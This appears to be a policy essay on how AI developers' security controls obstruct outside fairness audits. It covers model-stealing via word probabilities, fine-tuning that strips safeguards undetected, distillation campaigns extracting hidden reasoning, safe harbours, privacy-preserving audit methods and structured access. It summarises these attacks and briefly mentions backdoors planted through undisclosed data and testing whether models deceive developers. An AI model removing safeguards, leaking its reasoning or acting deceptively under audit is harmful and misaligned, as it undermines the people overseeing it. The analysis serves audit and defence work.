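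Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy. Tse and colleagues warn that customers can use such services to override a model's safeguards, and that even harmless training data can weaken them by accident. Developers can screen the uploaded data, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who removed safeguards through fine-tuning without being detected. Withdrawing the service is more reliable, but it prevents an auditor from checking whether equal treatment survives further training. The auditor could ask the developer to run the training, or could look for instructions that bring the bias back, as Tripathy and Buckmann did, since such instructions can be checked with queries alone.

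### Word probabilities

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Developers have a specific reason to hide these probabilities, which is that outsiders can use them to recover part of the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on commercial models with OpenAI's permission. The probabilities come from scores, which the model calculates for perhaps 100,000 possible words from a much shorter list of internal numbers. The scores therefore follow a pattern, and someone with enough of them can work out the length of the internal list and, up to a mathematical transformation, the weights of the model's final layer.

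Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They estimated that doing the same to a version of GPT-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000, but did not try it. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. One defence the researchers suggested is to let customers see probabilities or adjust the scores of chosen words, but not both in the same request, which makes the attack ten times more expensive. Hiding the probabilities altogether raises the cost further, but the attack remains possible as long as customers can adjust the scores.

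The danger so far is modest. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model. Developers that hide probabilities are mostly guarding against better future attacks.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that probabilities save an evaluator from asking the same question many times. Suppose a model would select one CV 30% of the time and its matched twin 28% of the time. An auditor who can see the probabilities needs only two queries to find the difference, while one who sees only "yes" or "no" would have to submit each CV about 4,000 times to measure it to within two percentage points. Losing access to probabilities matters much less when the auditor wants the average gap across thousands of pairs, because the random variation in single answers largely cancels out. Probabilities also help less with a model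 that reasons before it answers, since its reasoning changes from one run to the next.

### Hidden reasoning

Developers also hide much of the reasoning that models write before they answer, mainly to prevent *distillation*, which means training one model on another's output. Developers often distill their own models, but competitors have also done so without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In September, it attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort,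 first seen in July, to extract hidden reasoning from its models by manipulating conversations, without breaking into OpenAI's systems.

Copying threatens a developer's business, but Anthropic also considers it a safety risk because companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. A confidentiality agreement with the auditor could settle the business concern, but addressing the safety concern would also require the auditor to store the model's reasoning securely.

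Anthropic tested this control by comparing copies trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning with copies trained on summaries of it, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The copies trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding test, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Both results favour the control, though a copier limited to summaries still gets most of the benefit. Anthropic also warns that copiers can turn to other companies' models if those are less well protected.

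Fairness auditors probably lose little when developers hide reasoning. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, matched CVs revealed a bias that did not appear in the written reasoning. Auditors may lose more from a side effect of the new defences. Users with accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with the newest Claude models, which seems to rule out tests in which an auditor replays a conversation with one detail changed partway through.

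### Bulk queries and blocked accounts

Developers try to detect people copying their models partly by looking at request patterns, which can resemble those of an audit. In a 2026 advisory on the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, tell developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and accounts with the traffic of a large business. An auditor who repeated Gao, Jiang and Yan's hiring study from a new account would send 48,048 near-identical prompts and fit this description well.

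The agencies also advise developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers, so the copied data is less useful. If a developer did this to an auditor by mistake, the audit would measure the altered answers, and the auditor might never find out. No such case seems to be public, but the advice gives developers a legitimate reason to build a capability that a dishonest developer would use to pass an audit.

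An auditor could avoid the problem by registering with the developer, but then the developer would know which queries belong to the audit. A reasonable compromise is to run the full test through a registered account and repeat a small part of it through ordinary ones. If about 550 pairs are enough for the repeat, as they would be for GPT-3.5-turbo, it would take only 1,100 queries, which an ordinary customer could plausibly send over a few weeks. A clear difference between the two sets of results would suggest that the developer treats the registered account differently.

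许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of an attack. The effect of the bans is hard to judge because Anthropic introduced several defences together. Before the latest of these defences, copiers adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

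Companies have also suspended researchers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account without warning or explanation while the artist was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

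More recent measures could add to the difficulty. C# Corner's *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation Attacks Threatening Model Security* reports that Anthropic has tightened verification for educational and research access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information about suspected copying, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). If that information identifies accounts, an auditor whom one company wrongly suspects of copying could also have trouble getting access to the others' models.

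### Refusals and tests that use slurs

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check prompts and answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their filters cut the success rate of simulated attempts to bypass a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. But Zingg and colleagues note that black-box attacks on language models still often succeed.

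Filters that detect content about weapons or hacking should rarely interfere with a fairness audit, because CVs and loan applications involve neither. Bias tests are more likely to conflict with rules against hateful content. An auditor testing whether a moderation tool wrongly removes posts in African American English, or whether a model completes a sentence with a stereotype, may have to submit or elicit offensive text. Those rules are ordinary content moderation, so a developer could relax them for an auditor without making it easier to build a weapon.

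The wording of the rules can also deter auditors. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited inciting violence or hateful behaviour. OpenAI's terms also prohibited classifying people by personal traits or inferring sensitive attributes, which could cover a test of whether a model guesses an applicant's race from a name. Google prohibited fake personas meant to mislead others. Invented applicants probably don't break that rule if only the model reads about them, but an auditor would have to guess how Google interprets it. Davidson and colleagues conclude that some terms currently block academic tests of AI in sensitive uses such as job interviews.

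Many bias tests are not blocked. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models with bulk pairs, and Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven. But these studies are weak evidence of how often companies block such work, because a researcher whose account is suspended halfway may have nothing to publish. Longpre and colleagues similarly note that their own evidence leaves out people who were deterred from starting.

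Occasional mistaken refusals have little effect on a large audit. Anthropic's filter against the extraction of reasoning wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. At that rate, a test with 48,048 queries would lose at most 48 of them. Even if all 48 concerned the same group, the measured gap would change by no more than 0.2 percentage points. A test that contains many slurs could lose far more queries to a filter for hateful content. In that case, the auditor should count refusals separately for each group, because a model that refuses to assess one group's applications more often is treating that group differently.

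### Staged and government-limited release

Some developers release a powerful model to a few organisations first, so that defenders can prepare before attackers have it. Anthropic, for example, restricted Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, similarly released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. As Tse and colleagues describe, vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through an interface, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

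Governments can also restrict a model that is already on sale. Zingg and colleagues mention temporary US export controls on Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they became available again on 1 July. During those 19 days, an outside auditor could not have run even a black-box test on either model.

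There is little direct evidence on how much harm staged release prevents, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had released the model to everyone at once. The disadvantage for fairness auditors is easier to see, since the first testers are usually security specialists. A developer could include a fairness auditor among them at little extra risk, particularly if the auditor used the model with its safeguards on.

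| Control | Threat | Evidence that it helps | Audit method obstructed | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights | Theft and removal of safeguards | Good evidence of the harm a theft could do; no public count of thefts prevented | Tracing a disparity inside the model | White-box tests on the developer's servers |
| Limiting fine-tuning | Customers train away safeguards | Researchers have evaded screening; withdrawing the service closes the route | Checking whether equal treatment survives further training | Training run by the developer; tests with varied prompts |
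| Hiding word probabilities | Recovery of part of the model | Makes a proven attack more expensive | Measuring small differences with few queries | Repeated queries |
| Hiding reasoning | Copies without safeguards | Copiers harvest 90–99% less since new defences | Reading the reasoning for signs of bias | Matched pairs |
| Verifying users and blocking accounts | Copying and misuse through false accounts | Many bans, but copiers have adapted | Bulk or anonymous queries | A registered account, checked against ordinary ones |
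| Refusing dangerous topics | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Far fewer successful attacks in tests | Very few fairness tests | Counting refusals by group |
| Staged release | Attackers get new abilities before defenders are ready | Little direct evidence | All tests before general release | A fairness auditor among the first testers |

### Safe harbours for researchers

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer two kinds.

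A *legal safe harbour* would protect researchers from lawsuits, including claims under US laws against computer hacking and bypassing copyright protection. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and respect users' privacy. The protection would also cover behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, so a test that elicits slurs could qualify. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

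A *technical safe harbour* would protect researchers' accounts. Companies would let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or would give suspended researchers a transparent appeal and restore their accounts if the work proved legitimate.

One objection is that malicious users would pose as researchers. This is a weak objection to the legal version, because a court could examine afterwards what the person did, and anyone who broke the rules would lose the protection. It is stronger for the technical version, because a developer has to decide whether to block an account while the queries are still arriving, and copiers have already opened thousands of accounts under false pretences. Having a university vet researchers would help. The university could also protect auditors' independence by telling the developer which accounts to exempt but not what each one was testing.

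Developers have adopted only parts of the proposal. The 2024 review of seven leading developers, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found that none offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic research related to model safety" after seeing an early draft, but Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. A fairness auditor could reasonably be unsure whether research on bias qualifies.

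Researchers also petitioned for an exemption from US copyright law that would let them investigate bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress rejected the petition in October 2024, after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms and that an exemption would not help. If that is right, protecting researchers' accounts matters more than protecting researchers from copyright claims.

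In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that other organisations can adopt. An organisation that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and agrees not to sue, even if the researcher bypasses technical protections. The statement covers tests for an "unintended outcome", which could well include bias.

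The wording leaves three gaps for fairness auditors. The findings must primarily promote the security or safety of the system or "those who use" it, but the user of a hiring tool is the employer, not the applicant who is at risk. The statement doesn't mention account suspensions. It also covers only the adopting organisation's own systems, so a vendor that adopts it cannot authorise tests on the frontier model behind its hiring tool. In the same month, Davidson and colleagues were still calling for a standard "Research Use" addendum to developers' terms.

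### The case for publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the obstacles in the table. The developer can't suspend the auditor, hide the probabilities or alter the answers. The experiments on how models represent race depended on open weights. Zingg and colleagues note that much of what is known about language models' security flaws came from research on open-weight models, and that this research also proved useful for closed models.

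In October 2026, however, Zingg and colleagues concluded that even if a developer published a model's weights, training data and training code, users would still have to rely on the developer's honesty. Training the same model twice on the same data gives different weights, so retraining it would not prove that the published data produced the published model, and few organisations could afford to try. Techniques for verifying training have worked on models with about a billion parameters but are not yet practical for frontier models.

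An auditor trying to trace a disparity to its source may blame the wrong thing if the published data is not what the developer used. Even an honest developer may have trained on text written by another company's closed model, and a model can inherit biases from such text. The auditor could not then trace the disparity to its source, because they cannot inspect the closed model.

The objection is much weaker for measuring a disparity. A bank that runs published weights on its own computers can give the auditor exactly the model it uses, and the auditor can check that the files match. The developer then cannot secretly replace the model after the audit, although the bank still could. The auditor can measure the disparity without knowing how the model was trained.

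Zingg and colleagues' security argument is harder to answer. Attacks that use a model's weights can be more effective than the best black-box attacks, and some also work on other models, so publishing one model's weights can make closed models less safe. Defenders learn from the same access, but even after a developer repairs a flaw, attackers can keep using the old version. Zingg and colleagues therefore judge that openness currently favours attackers, though they add that this may not be much of a concern yet and could become more serious as models grow more capable.

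The size of the risk depends on what the model can do. Tse and colleagues' framework, which the research organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026, sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk would remain acceptable even if someone removed its safeguards. For a yellow-zone model, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for instance by giving vetted researchers and outside auditors access first. The developer should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

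The framework sets a stricter standard for open-weight models than for closed ones, because one skilled team can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and share the altered model with everyone else. Developers should therefore test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make. Open-weight models much less capable than the best closed ones need only lighter checks, because publishing them adds little to what attackers already have.

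These are sensible principles, but they leave a lot to the developer's judgement. The framework recommends weighing a model's abilities, its likely attackers, the conditions of its use and society's defences together, without a separate test for each, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Z.AI also has a direct interest in how models are classified, since it publishes open-weight models, and the three US agencies name it among the companies that copied American models.

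Filtering dangerous material out of training data could make more models safe to publish. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later attempts to restore the dangerous abilities far better than models made safe after training, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks. A model trained without information on making pathogens more dangerous could still screen CVs, and a fairness auditor could examine every part of it. However, an attacker could supply the missing information in a prompt, and researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities. Filtering is likely to be harder for cyberattacks than for biology, because a model that learns to find and fix software flaws also learns much of what it needs to exploit them.

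## Training data, usage logs and protected characteristics

Stealing a model's weights lets someone run the model, whereas stealing related records, such as training data or users' conversations, mostly yields information about people. A rival could use stolen training data to build its own model, but only with a great deal of computing power. The security case for withholding these records is therefore generally weaker than the case for guarding weights, while the privacy case is stronger.

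### Training data

Training data, including the labels a model learned to predict, can help an auditor explain a disparity, as in Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health algorithm. But the auditor still has to test the finished model, because the developer may have corrected a skew in later training or introduced a new one.

When training data is open, outsiders can search it for harmful content. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes lists of image links and captions for training AI models. In 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe searched its list of 400 million images and found pornography, slurs and racist stereotypes. Searches for ordinary words for women of some ethnic groups returned sexual images. An auditor testing an image generator might notice the same pattern in its pictures, but couldn't tell from the pictures alone what caused it.

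In 2022 LAION published a much larger list, LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew its datasets, removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations, and issued a cleaned version in August 2024.

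Thiel could do this work because the list was public, but for more than a year anybody else could have used the same list to find the images. In 2024 Human Rights Watch, which had checked less than 0.0001% of the entries, reported that LAION-5B also linked to photographs of identifiable Brazilian children. LAION could clean its own list, but not the copies other people had downloaded or the models they had trained. Thiel relied largely on automated comparison with known abuse images, and a few vetted researchers could have done the same before LAION published the list.

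Publishing a dataset also doesn't prove that the developer used it, since retraining on the same data normally gives slightly different weights each time. In September 2026 the company Gensyn tried to solve this by releasing a small language model, OPEN-1B, with all its pretraining data, its code, and a copy of the model saved every 100 steps of training. As *OPEN-1B* explains, the differences arise because computers round each addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. Gensyn fixed the order of the additions on every type of chip it supports, along with the order of the documents and the random numbers. Anybody can replay a training step on ordinary hardware and check that the result exactly matches the published one.

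An auditor who traces a bias in OPEN-1B to certain documents can confirm that the model learned from them. Probabilistic checks take less compute but could miss a few undisclosed documents, which can be enough to plant a backdoor.

The model has only 1.61 billion parameters, however. Even at that size, one machine cannot feasibly replay the whole run, so Gensyn relies on many independent auditors to check different steps. Checking a frontier model this way would take far more computing power, and its developer would have to publish data that it now keeps secret for commercial and legal reasons. LAION's experience suggests that somebody may also find illegal or private material in OPEN-1B's data. If Gensyn removes that material, the public can no longer replay the steps that used it.

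### Usage logs

Logs record how a system treated real people, which is the evidence O'Neil prefers. For instance, a chatbot's logs might show that it refuses more requests from people who write in a particular dialect. Security teams also want logs, and want them kept for a long time, because some misuse is visible only across many conversations. But users who have asked about an illness or a violent partner may want the developer to delete all their logs.

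Developers try to balance these interests in their retention rules. Under a policy announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps consumers' chats for up to five years if the consumers allow it to train on them, and for 30 days otherwise. If its safety systems flag a chat as a violation, it can keep the chat for two years and the safety scores for seven. An auditor looking for chats from six months earlier would mostly find flagged chats and chats from people who had agreed to training, and neither group is likely to be typical.

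OpenAI also uses a 30-day period. It keeps conversations in searchable tables for that long before deleting or compressing them, according to a July 2026 court filing by the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes The New York Times. Their copyright lawsuit against OpenAI has become the most prominent recent dispute over access to logs, and a fairness auditor would probably meet the same obstacles.

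In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise delete. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI objects that the order covered chats users had chosen to delete, and says it later restored users' control. The publishers suing OpenAI asked for a sample of 120 million conversations but accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then resisted producing all 20 million. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, the judge rejected its privacy objection because the logs were relevant, had no names attached and were protected by several other safeguards.

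OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made using an AI tool, about 950 per conversation. The judge called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI also had to replace over a million conversations in the sample because it had continued to delete logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the company in March to produce 88 million output logs.

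The publishers asked for sanctions in July, alleging that OpenAI had hidden its ability to search its logs for two years. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said it was defending its users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

Heavy redaction would damage a fairness audit even more than a copyright case. A publisher can still recognise its own article after OpenAI removes the user's name from a conversation, but an auditor may have no other clue to the user's ethnicity. Yet users have reason to object if outsiders read their unredacted chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that OpenAI let reviewers at other companies read conversations without consent.

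A few logs contain dangerous information. Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that on 3 December 2026 a US judge ordered OpenAI to unseal the conversations of a teenager who had carried out a school shooting. The judge allowed narrow redactions, including of any practical guidance on making weapons or explosives. Similar redactions seem sensible for fairness audits, because an auditor comparing refusal rates needs to know whether the model refused a request, but rarely needs the instructions it gave if it didn't.

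### When nobody recorded the group

Even complete logs may not be enough for a fairness audit. If an employer has the score and outcome of every applicant but never asked who was disabled, an auditor can calculate the overall selection rate but not the rate for disabled applicants. Access to the model's weights wouldn't help, because they don't show which applicants were disabled either.

The employer could ask applicants about their race, disability or sexual orientation, but applicants may fear that the answers will count against them, and European law restricts the use of such data. An auditor can sometimes guess race from names and addresses, but this is unreliable for individuals and of little use for disability or sexual orientation. Alternatively, someone other than the employer could ask and store the answers in a form that the employer can't read.

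He and colleagues designed a system of this kind with InfoJobs, a Spanish recruitment platform. It uses *secure multi-party computation*, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. The system works as follows:

1. After learning the hiring decision, the applicant goes to a web page run by a trusted third party, such as a research centre, and chooses whether to state their group.
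2. The third party turns the answer into a number, G. Applicants who decline get a dummy value, so the employer can't tell who answered.
3. The third party picks a random number, R. It sends G + R to the employer, keeps −R, and deletes G and R.
4. The employer's and the third party's computers use the two shares to calculate selection rates for each group, without reconstructing anyone's answer in readable form.

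For example, suppose four people apply, all of them answer, and women are coded as 1 and men as 0.

| Applicant | G | R | Employer's share | Third party's share | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 38 | −37 | Yes |
| B | 0 | −12 | −12 | 12 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 5 | 6 | −5 | No |
| D | 0 | 21 | 21 | −21 | Yes |

The employer's shares add up to 53 and the third party's to −51. Together they make 2, the number of women. For the three selected applicants, the totals are 47 and −46, so one selected applicant was a woman. The selection rate is therefore 1/2 for women and 2/2 for men, and the employer still can't tell whether the woman it selected was A, B or D. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large number, so that a share on its own reveals nothing about the group. They also need a secure equality test to leave out the dummy values and handle more than two groups.

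On synthetic pools of 10 to 10,000 candidates, the system's results differed from an ordinary calculation by about 0.000000001 on average. InfoJobs then ran the system on 1,778,532 real applications from the first half of 2024 in about 46 minutes, which is fast enough for routine monitoring. However, InfoJobs acted as the third party itself and used only age and gender, which candidates had already given to the platform. The trial therefore didn't test whether applicants would trust an outside organisation with more sensitive facts.

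Some privacy risks also remain. The third party briefly sees each answer before splitting it, and the two organisations could reconstruct all the answers if they colluded. The results can also reveal a person's answer to the employer, for example if the count of disabled applicants rises by one on a day when only one person is added. Daily updates, which the InfoJobs dashboard supports, make this more likely, so the system should add people in batches and withhold results for very small groups. The method also does not stop an employer from entering false hiring decisions, because it assumes that both parties follow the rules.

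### Willingness to donate

The system also depends on people answering. In *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries and analysed 795 of the responses. They recruited 300 extra non-white participants. Participants rated the features of possible systems and chose between pairs of designs.

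On ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100, anonymisation and encryption alone scored 76.2, and also splitting storage between organisations raised this to 86.5. Respondents were happier for a research centre to hold the data (76.9) than for a commercial company to hold it (56.7). More surprisingly, they preferred a system that also collected their qualifications and hiring outcomes to one that collected only demographic data, perhaps because they thought the fuller data would be more useful.

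When people ranked seven features directly, they put privacy protection first and payment last, but payment mattered most when they chose between whole designs. A $5 gift card scored 79.9, against 40.3 for no payment. An auditor could pay donors, but large payments might make it harder to argue that donors consented freely.

In this survey, non-white respondents were more willing than white respondents to accept basic privacy protection (ratings of 80.2 and 73.6), although people often worry that minorities will be the least willing to share. This is encouraging, but respondents were rating hypothetical systems, so the figures are not the percentage who would donate. Respondents were also members of a paid survey site, and were presumably more comfortable than most people with answering personal questions.

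Selective participation matters more than low participation. Suppose an employer selects 20 of 100 disabled applicants (20%) and 270 of 900 other applicants (30%). Half of the other applicants donate their data whatever their result, but disabled applicants donate half the time if selected and only a fifth of the time if rejected. The disabled donors then include 10 people who were selected and 16 who were rejected, so the audit would show a selection rate of 38% for disabled applicants and 30% for everybody else.

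The system described by He et al. asks applicants for data after the hiring decision so that they feel free to refuse. This is legally sensible, but it means the decision may affect who donates, and He et al. acknowledge that nobody knows how it does. If donation depends on facts in the records, such as education, an auditor can adjust by giving more weight to under-represented donors, but if it depends on disability itself, the auditor can't tell from the records how much to adjust.

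The cautious alternative is to calculate the range of possible answers. In the example, 524 people didn't donate, and any of them might be disabled. The true selection rate for disabled applicants could be anywhere from about 2% to 91%, which is too wide a range to be useful. The rate for everybody else would be much less uncertain because that group is much larger.

### A protected dataset

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose P2NIA, which would replace queries with a released dataset. It assumes that the platform already knows each person's group. The auditor specifies how many records it needs and which group it wants to study. The platform then runs its model on its own data and releases the results once, in noisy or synthetic form.

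The protection comes from *differential privacy*, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. For every person and every set of possible results S, a method with privacy budget ε must satisfy

P(result in S, without the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, with the person)

A smaller ε makes the two probabilities more alike, so the result reveals less about whether the person was in the data.

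*Randomised response*, one of the methods P2NIA uses, is the easiest to follow. The platform keeps each yes-or-no answer with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and reverses it otherwise. If ε is about 1.1, p is 3/4. Suppose 40% of the altered answers are "yes". The auditor knows p, so it can estimate the true share as (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 30%, although it can't be sure of any individual's answer.

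Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested three versions of P2NIA on two sets of US census records, using models that predicted who earned more than $50,000. On the older dataset, P2NIA estimated the demographic parity gap more accurately than a black-box audit at every privacy level tested. At ε = 10, the two versions that generated synthetic records also had clearly lower errors on equal opportunity and a related measure. The third version, randomised response, did about as well as the black-box audit or better. On the newer dataset, the synthetic versions gave unstable results at intermediate privacy levels.

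The experiments favour P2NIA in two ways. First, the black-box auditor chose every attribute at random, so it was as likely to invent a 20-year-old widow as a married 45-year-old. A real auditor would do better. Second, ε = 10 provides very little privacy. By the formula above, randomised response would reverse only about one yes-or-no answer in 22,000. Some companies use large privacy budgets (Apple has reported values of 4 and 8), but the accuracy at ε = 10 is a poor guide to what an auditor would get with strong protection.

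### Noise and small groups

Strong privacy protection reduces an audit's accuracy most for small groups. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are disabled, and the platform reverses a quarter of all the answers. On average, 15 of the disabled applicants still appear as disabled, but so do 245 of the others. The true share of disabled applicants is 2%, but the auditor's estimate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the auditor can't tell whether any applicants were disabled, let alone whether the employer treated them fairly.

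Adding noise to the totals is much more efficient than adding it to each person's record, but somebody must then hold the true records. The usual method adds random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε people to a count, which is about 2.8 people at ε = 0.5. In the earlier New York example, an error of 2.8 in the number selected would move the selection rate by 0.2 percentage points for 1,390 men and by 17 points for the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women.

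Simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues show a similar pattern. According to the summary by He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, noisy totals gave reliable fairness measures with 1,000 people at ε = 0.5, but the auditor needed more than 5,000 people at ε = 0.05. These figures are in addition to the sample sizes that any audit needs.

Secure multi-party computation avoids this loss of accuracy because it adds no noise, but its exact results can expose members of small groups. An auditor could combine the two methods by calculating the totals on split data and adding noise only to the results. Small groups would still be hard to measure, so pooling records over a longer period or from several employers before publishing would help.

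### Housing adverts on Meta

Meta has used privacy-protected estimates of race on a very large scale. The US Department of Justice alleged that the company's advertising system discriminated in deciding who saw housing adverts, and the two sides settled in June 2022. Meta had no record of its American users' race, so it had to estimate it.

It uses a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and places:

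P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

For example, suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White, and that Black people are three times as likely as White people to live in a certain postcode area. The odds that someone with that surname in that area is Black are 60 × 3 to 40, which gives an estimated probability of 82%. The estimate will often be wrong for individuals, but many of the errors cancel out in a large group.

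Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System for housing adverts in January 2023. Once enough people have seen an advert, the system counts them by estimated race and applies differential privacy to the totals. It compares the result with the mix of people eligible to see the advert, then adjusts Meta's bids for advertising space to bring the two closer. The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, the difference be no more than 10% for 81.0% of the adverts it covered when measured by race, and for 91.7% when measured by sex. An outside firm, Guidehouse, had to verify compliance.

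This is evidence that a company can monitor race without keeping a readable list of everybody's race, and it is much stronger than evidence from a simulation. The method works partly because adverts reach large audiences, so noise and errors in the estimates are easier to tolerate. An employer with 17 applicants from a group could not expect the same accuracy.

It is less clear that the system has widened access to housing adverts. Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen, John Heidemann and Aleksandra Korolova tested it with real adverts and reported in 2025 that it reduced the differences between groups but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement allowed this because its target was how evenly Meta showed the adverts, and Meta could meet that target by showing them to fewer people in the favoured group.

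## Supervised access for vetted outsiders

Noisy totals and protected datasets let an auditor study a system's decisions without using the system itself. Auditors need more direct access to examine an unreleased model or follow up a surprising result. *Structured access* provides this by letting people use a model or data under rules that limit who may do what, without giving them a copy.

Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, proposed this kind of access in 2022 as an alternative to publishing models. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets outsiders use it remotely, which makes it much easier to restrict what they can do and to stop them from getting around the restrictions by altering or reverse-engineering the model. The developer can set looser rules for a known auditor than for an anonymous customer because it can vet the auditor and enforce a contract.

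### From interfaces to desks

In the shallowest form, a researcher sends prompts to the model as a customer would, but with fewer obstacles. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says the developer can switch off its filters, offer a version of the model that does not refuse requests, show the model's reasoning, or keep an old version running so that others can repeat a test. The old version would probably be most useful to a fairness auditor. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such tests can be rushed. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

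An extended interface also returns internal values, such as word probabilities and activations, and may let the researcher fine-tune the model remotely. An auditor could use this interface to remove information about race from a closed model's activations, as Karvonen and Marks did with open-weight models, while the weights stayed on the server. The activations would reveal some details of the model's design, including the length of its activation vectors, but a confidentiality agreement could cover those details.

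Remote access requires the auditor to have login details, which a thief could steal. In an on-site inspection, the auditor instead works on the developer's machines, perhaps in a locked room with an escort. Experts in US patent cases already inspect source code this way. They read it on the other side's secured computers and take no copies away, and the owner logs every visit.

The deepest form of supervised access is an *embedded assessment*, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Embedded evaluators can attend meetings, question engineers, and compare written procedures with what people do, whereas an inspector who visits for a day mostly sees what the company has prepared.

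The January paper by Charnock and colleagues separates access to the model, information about it, and time to work. It combines the first two into three levels: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. The paper suggests the first level for minor updates or low-risk models, and the third for models whose capabilities have risen steeply.

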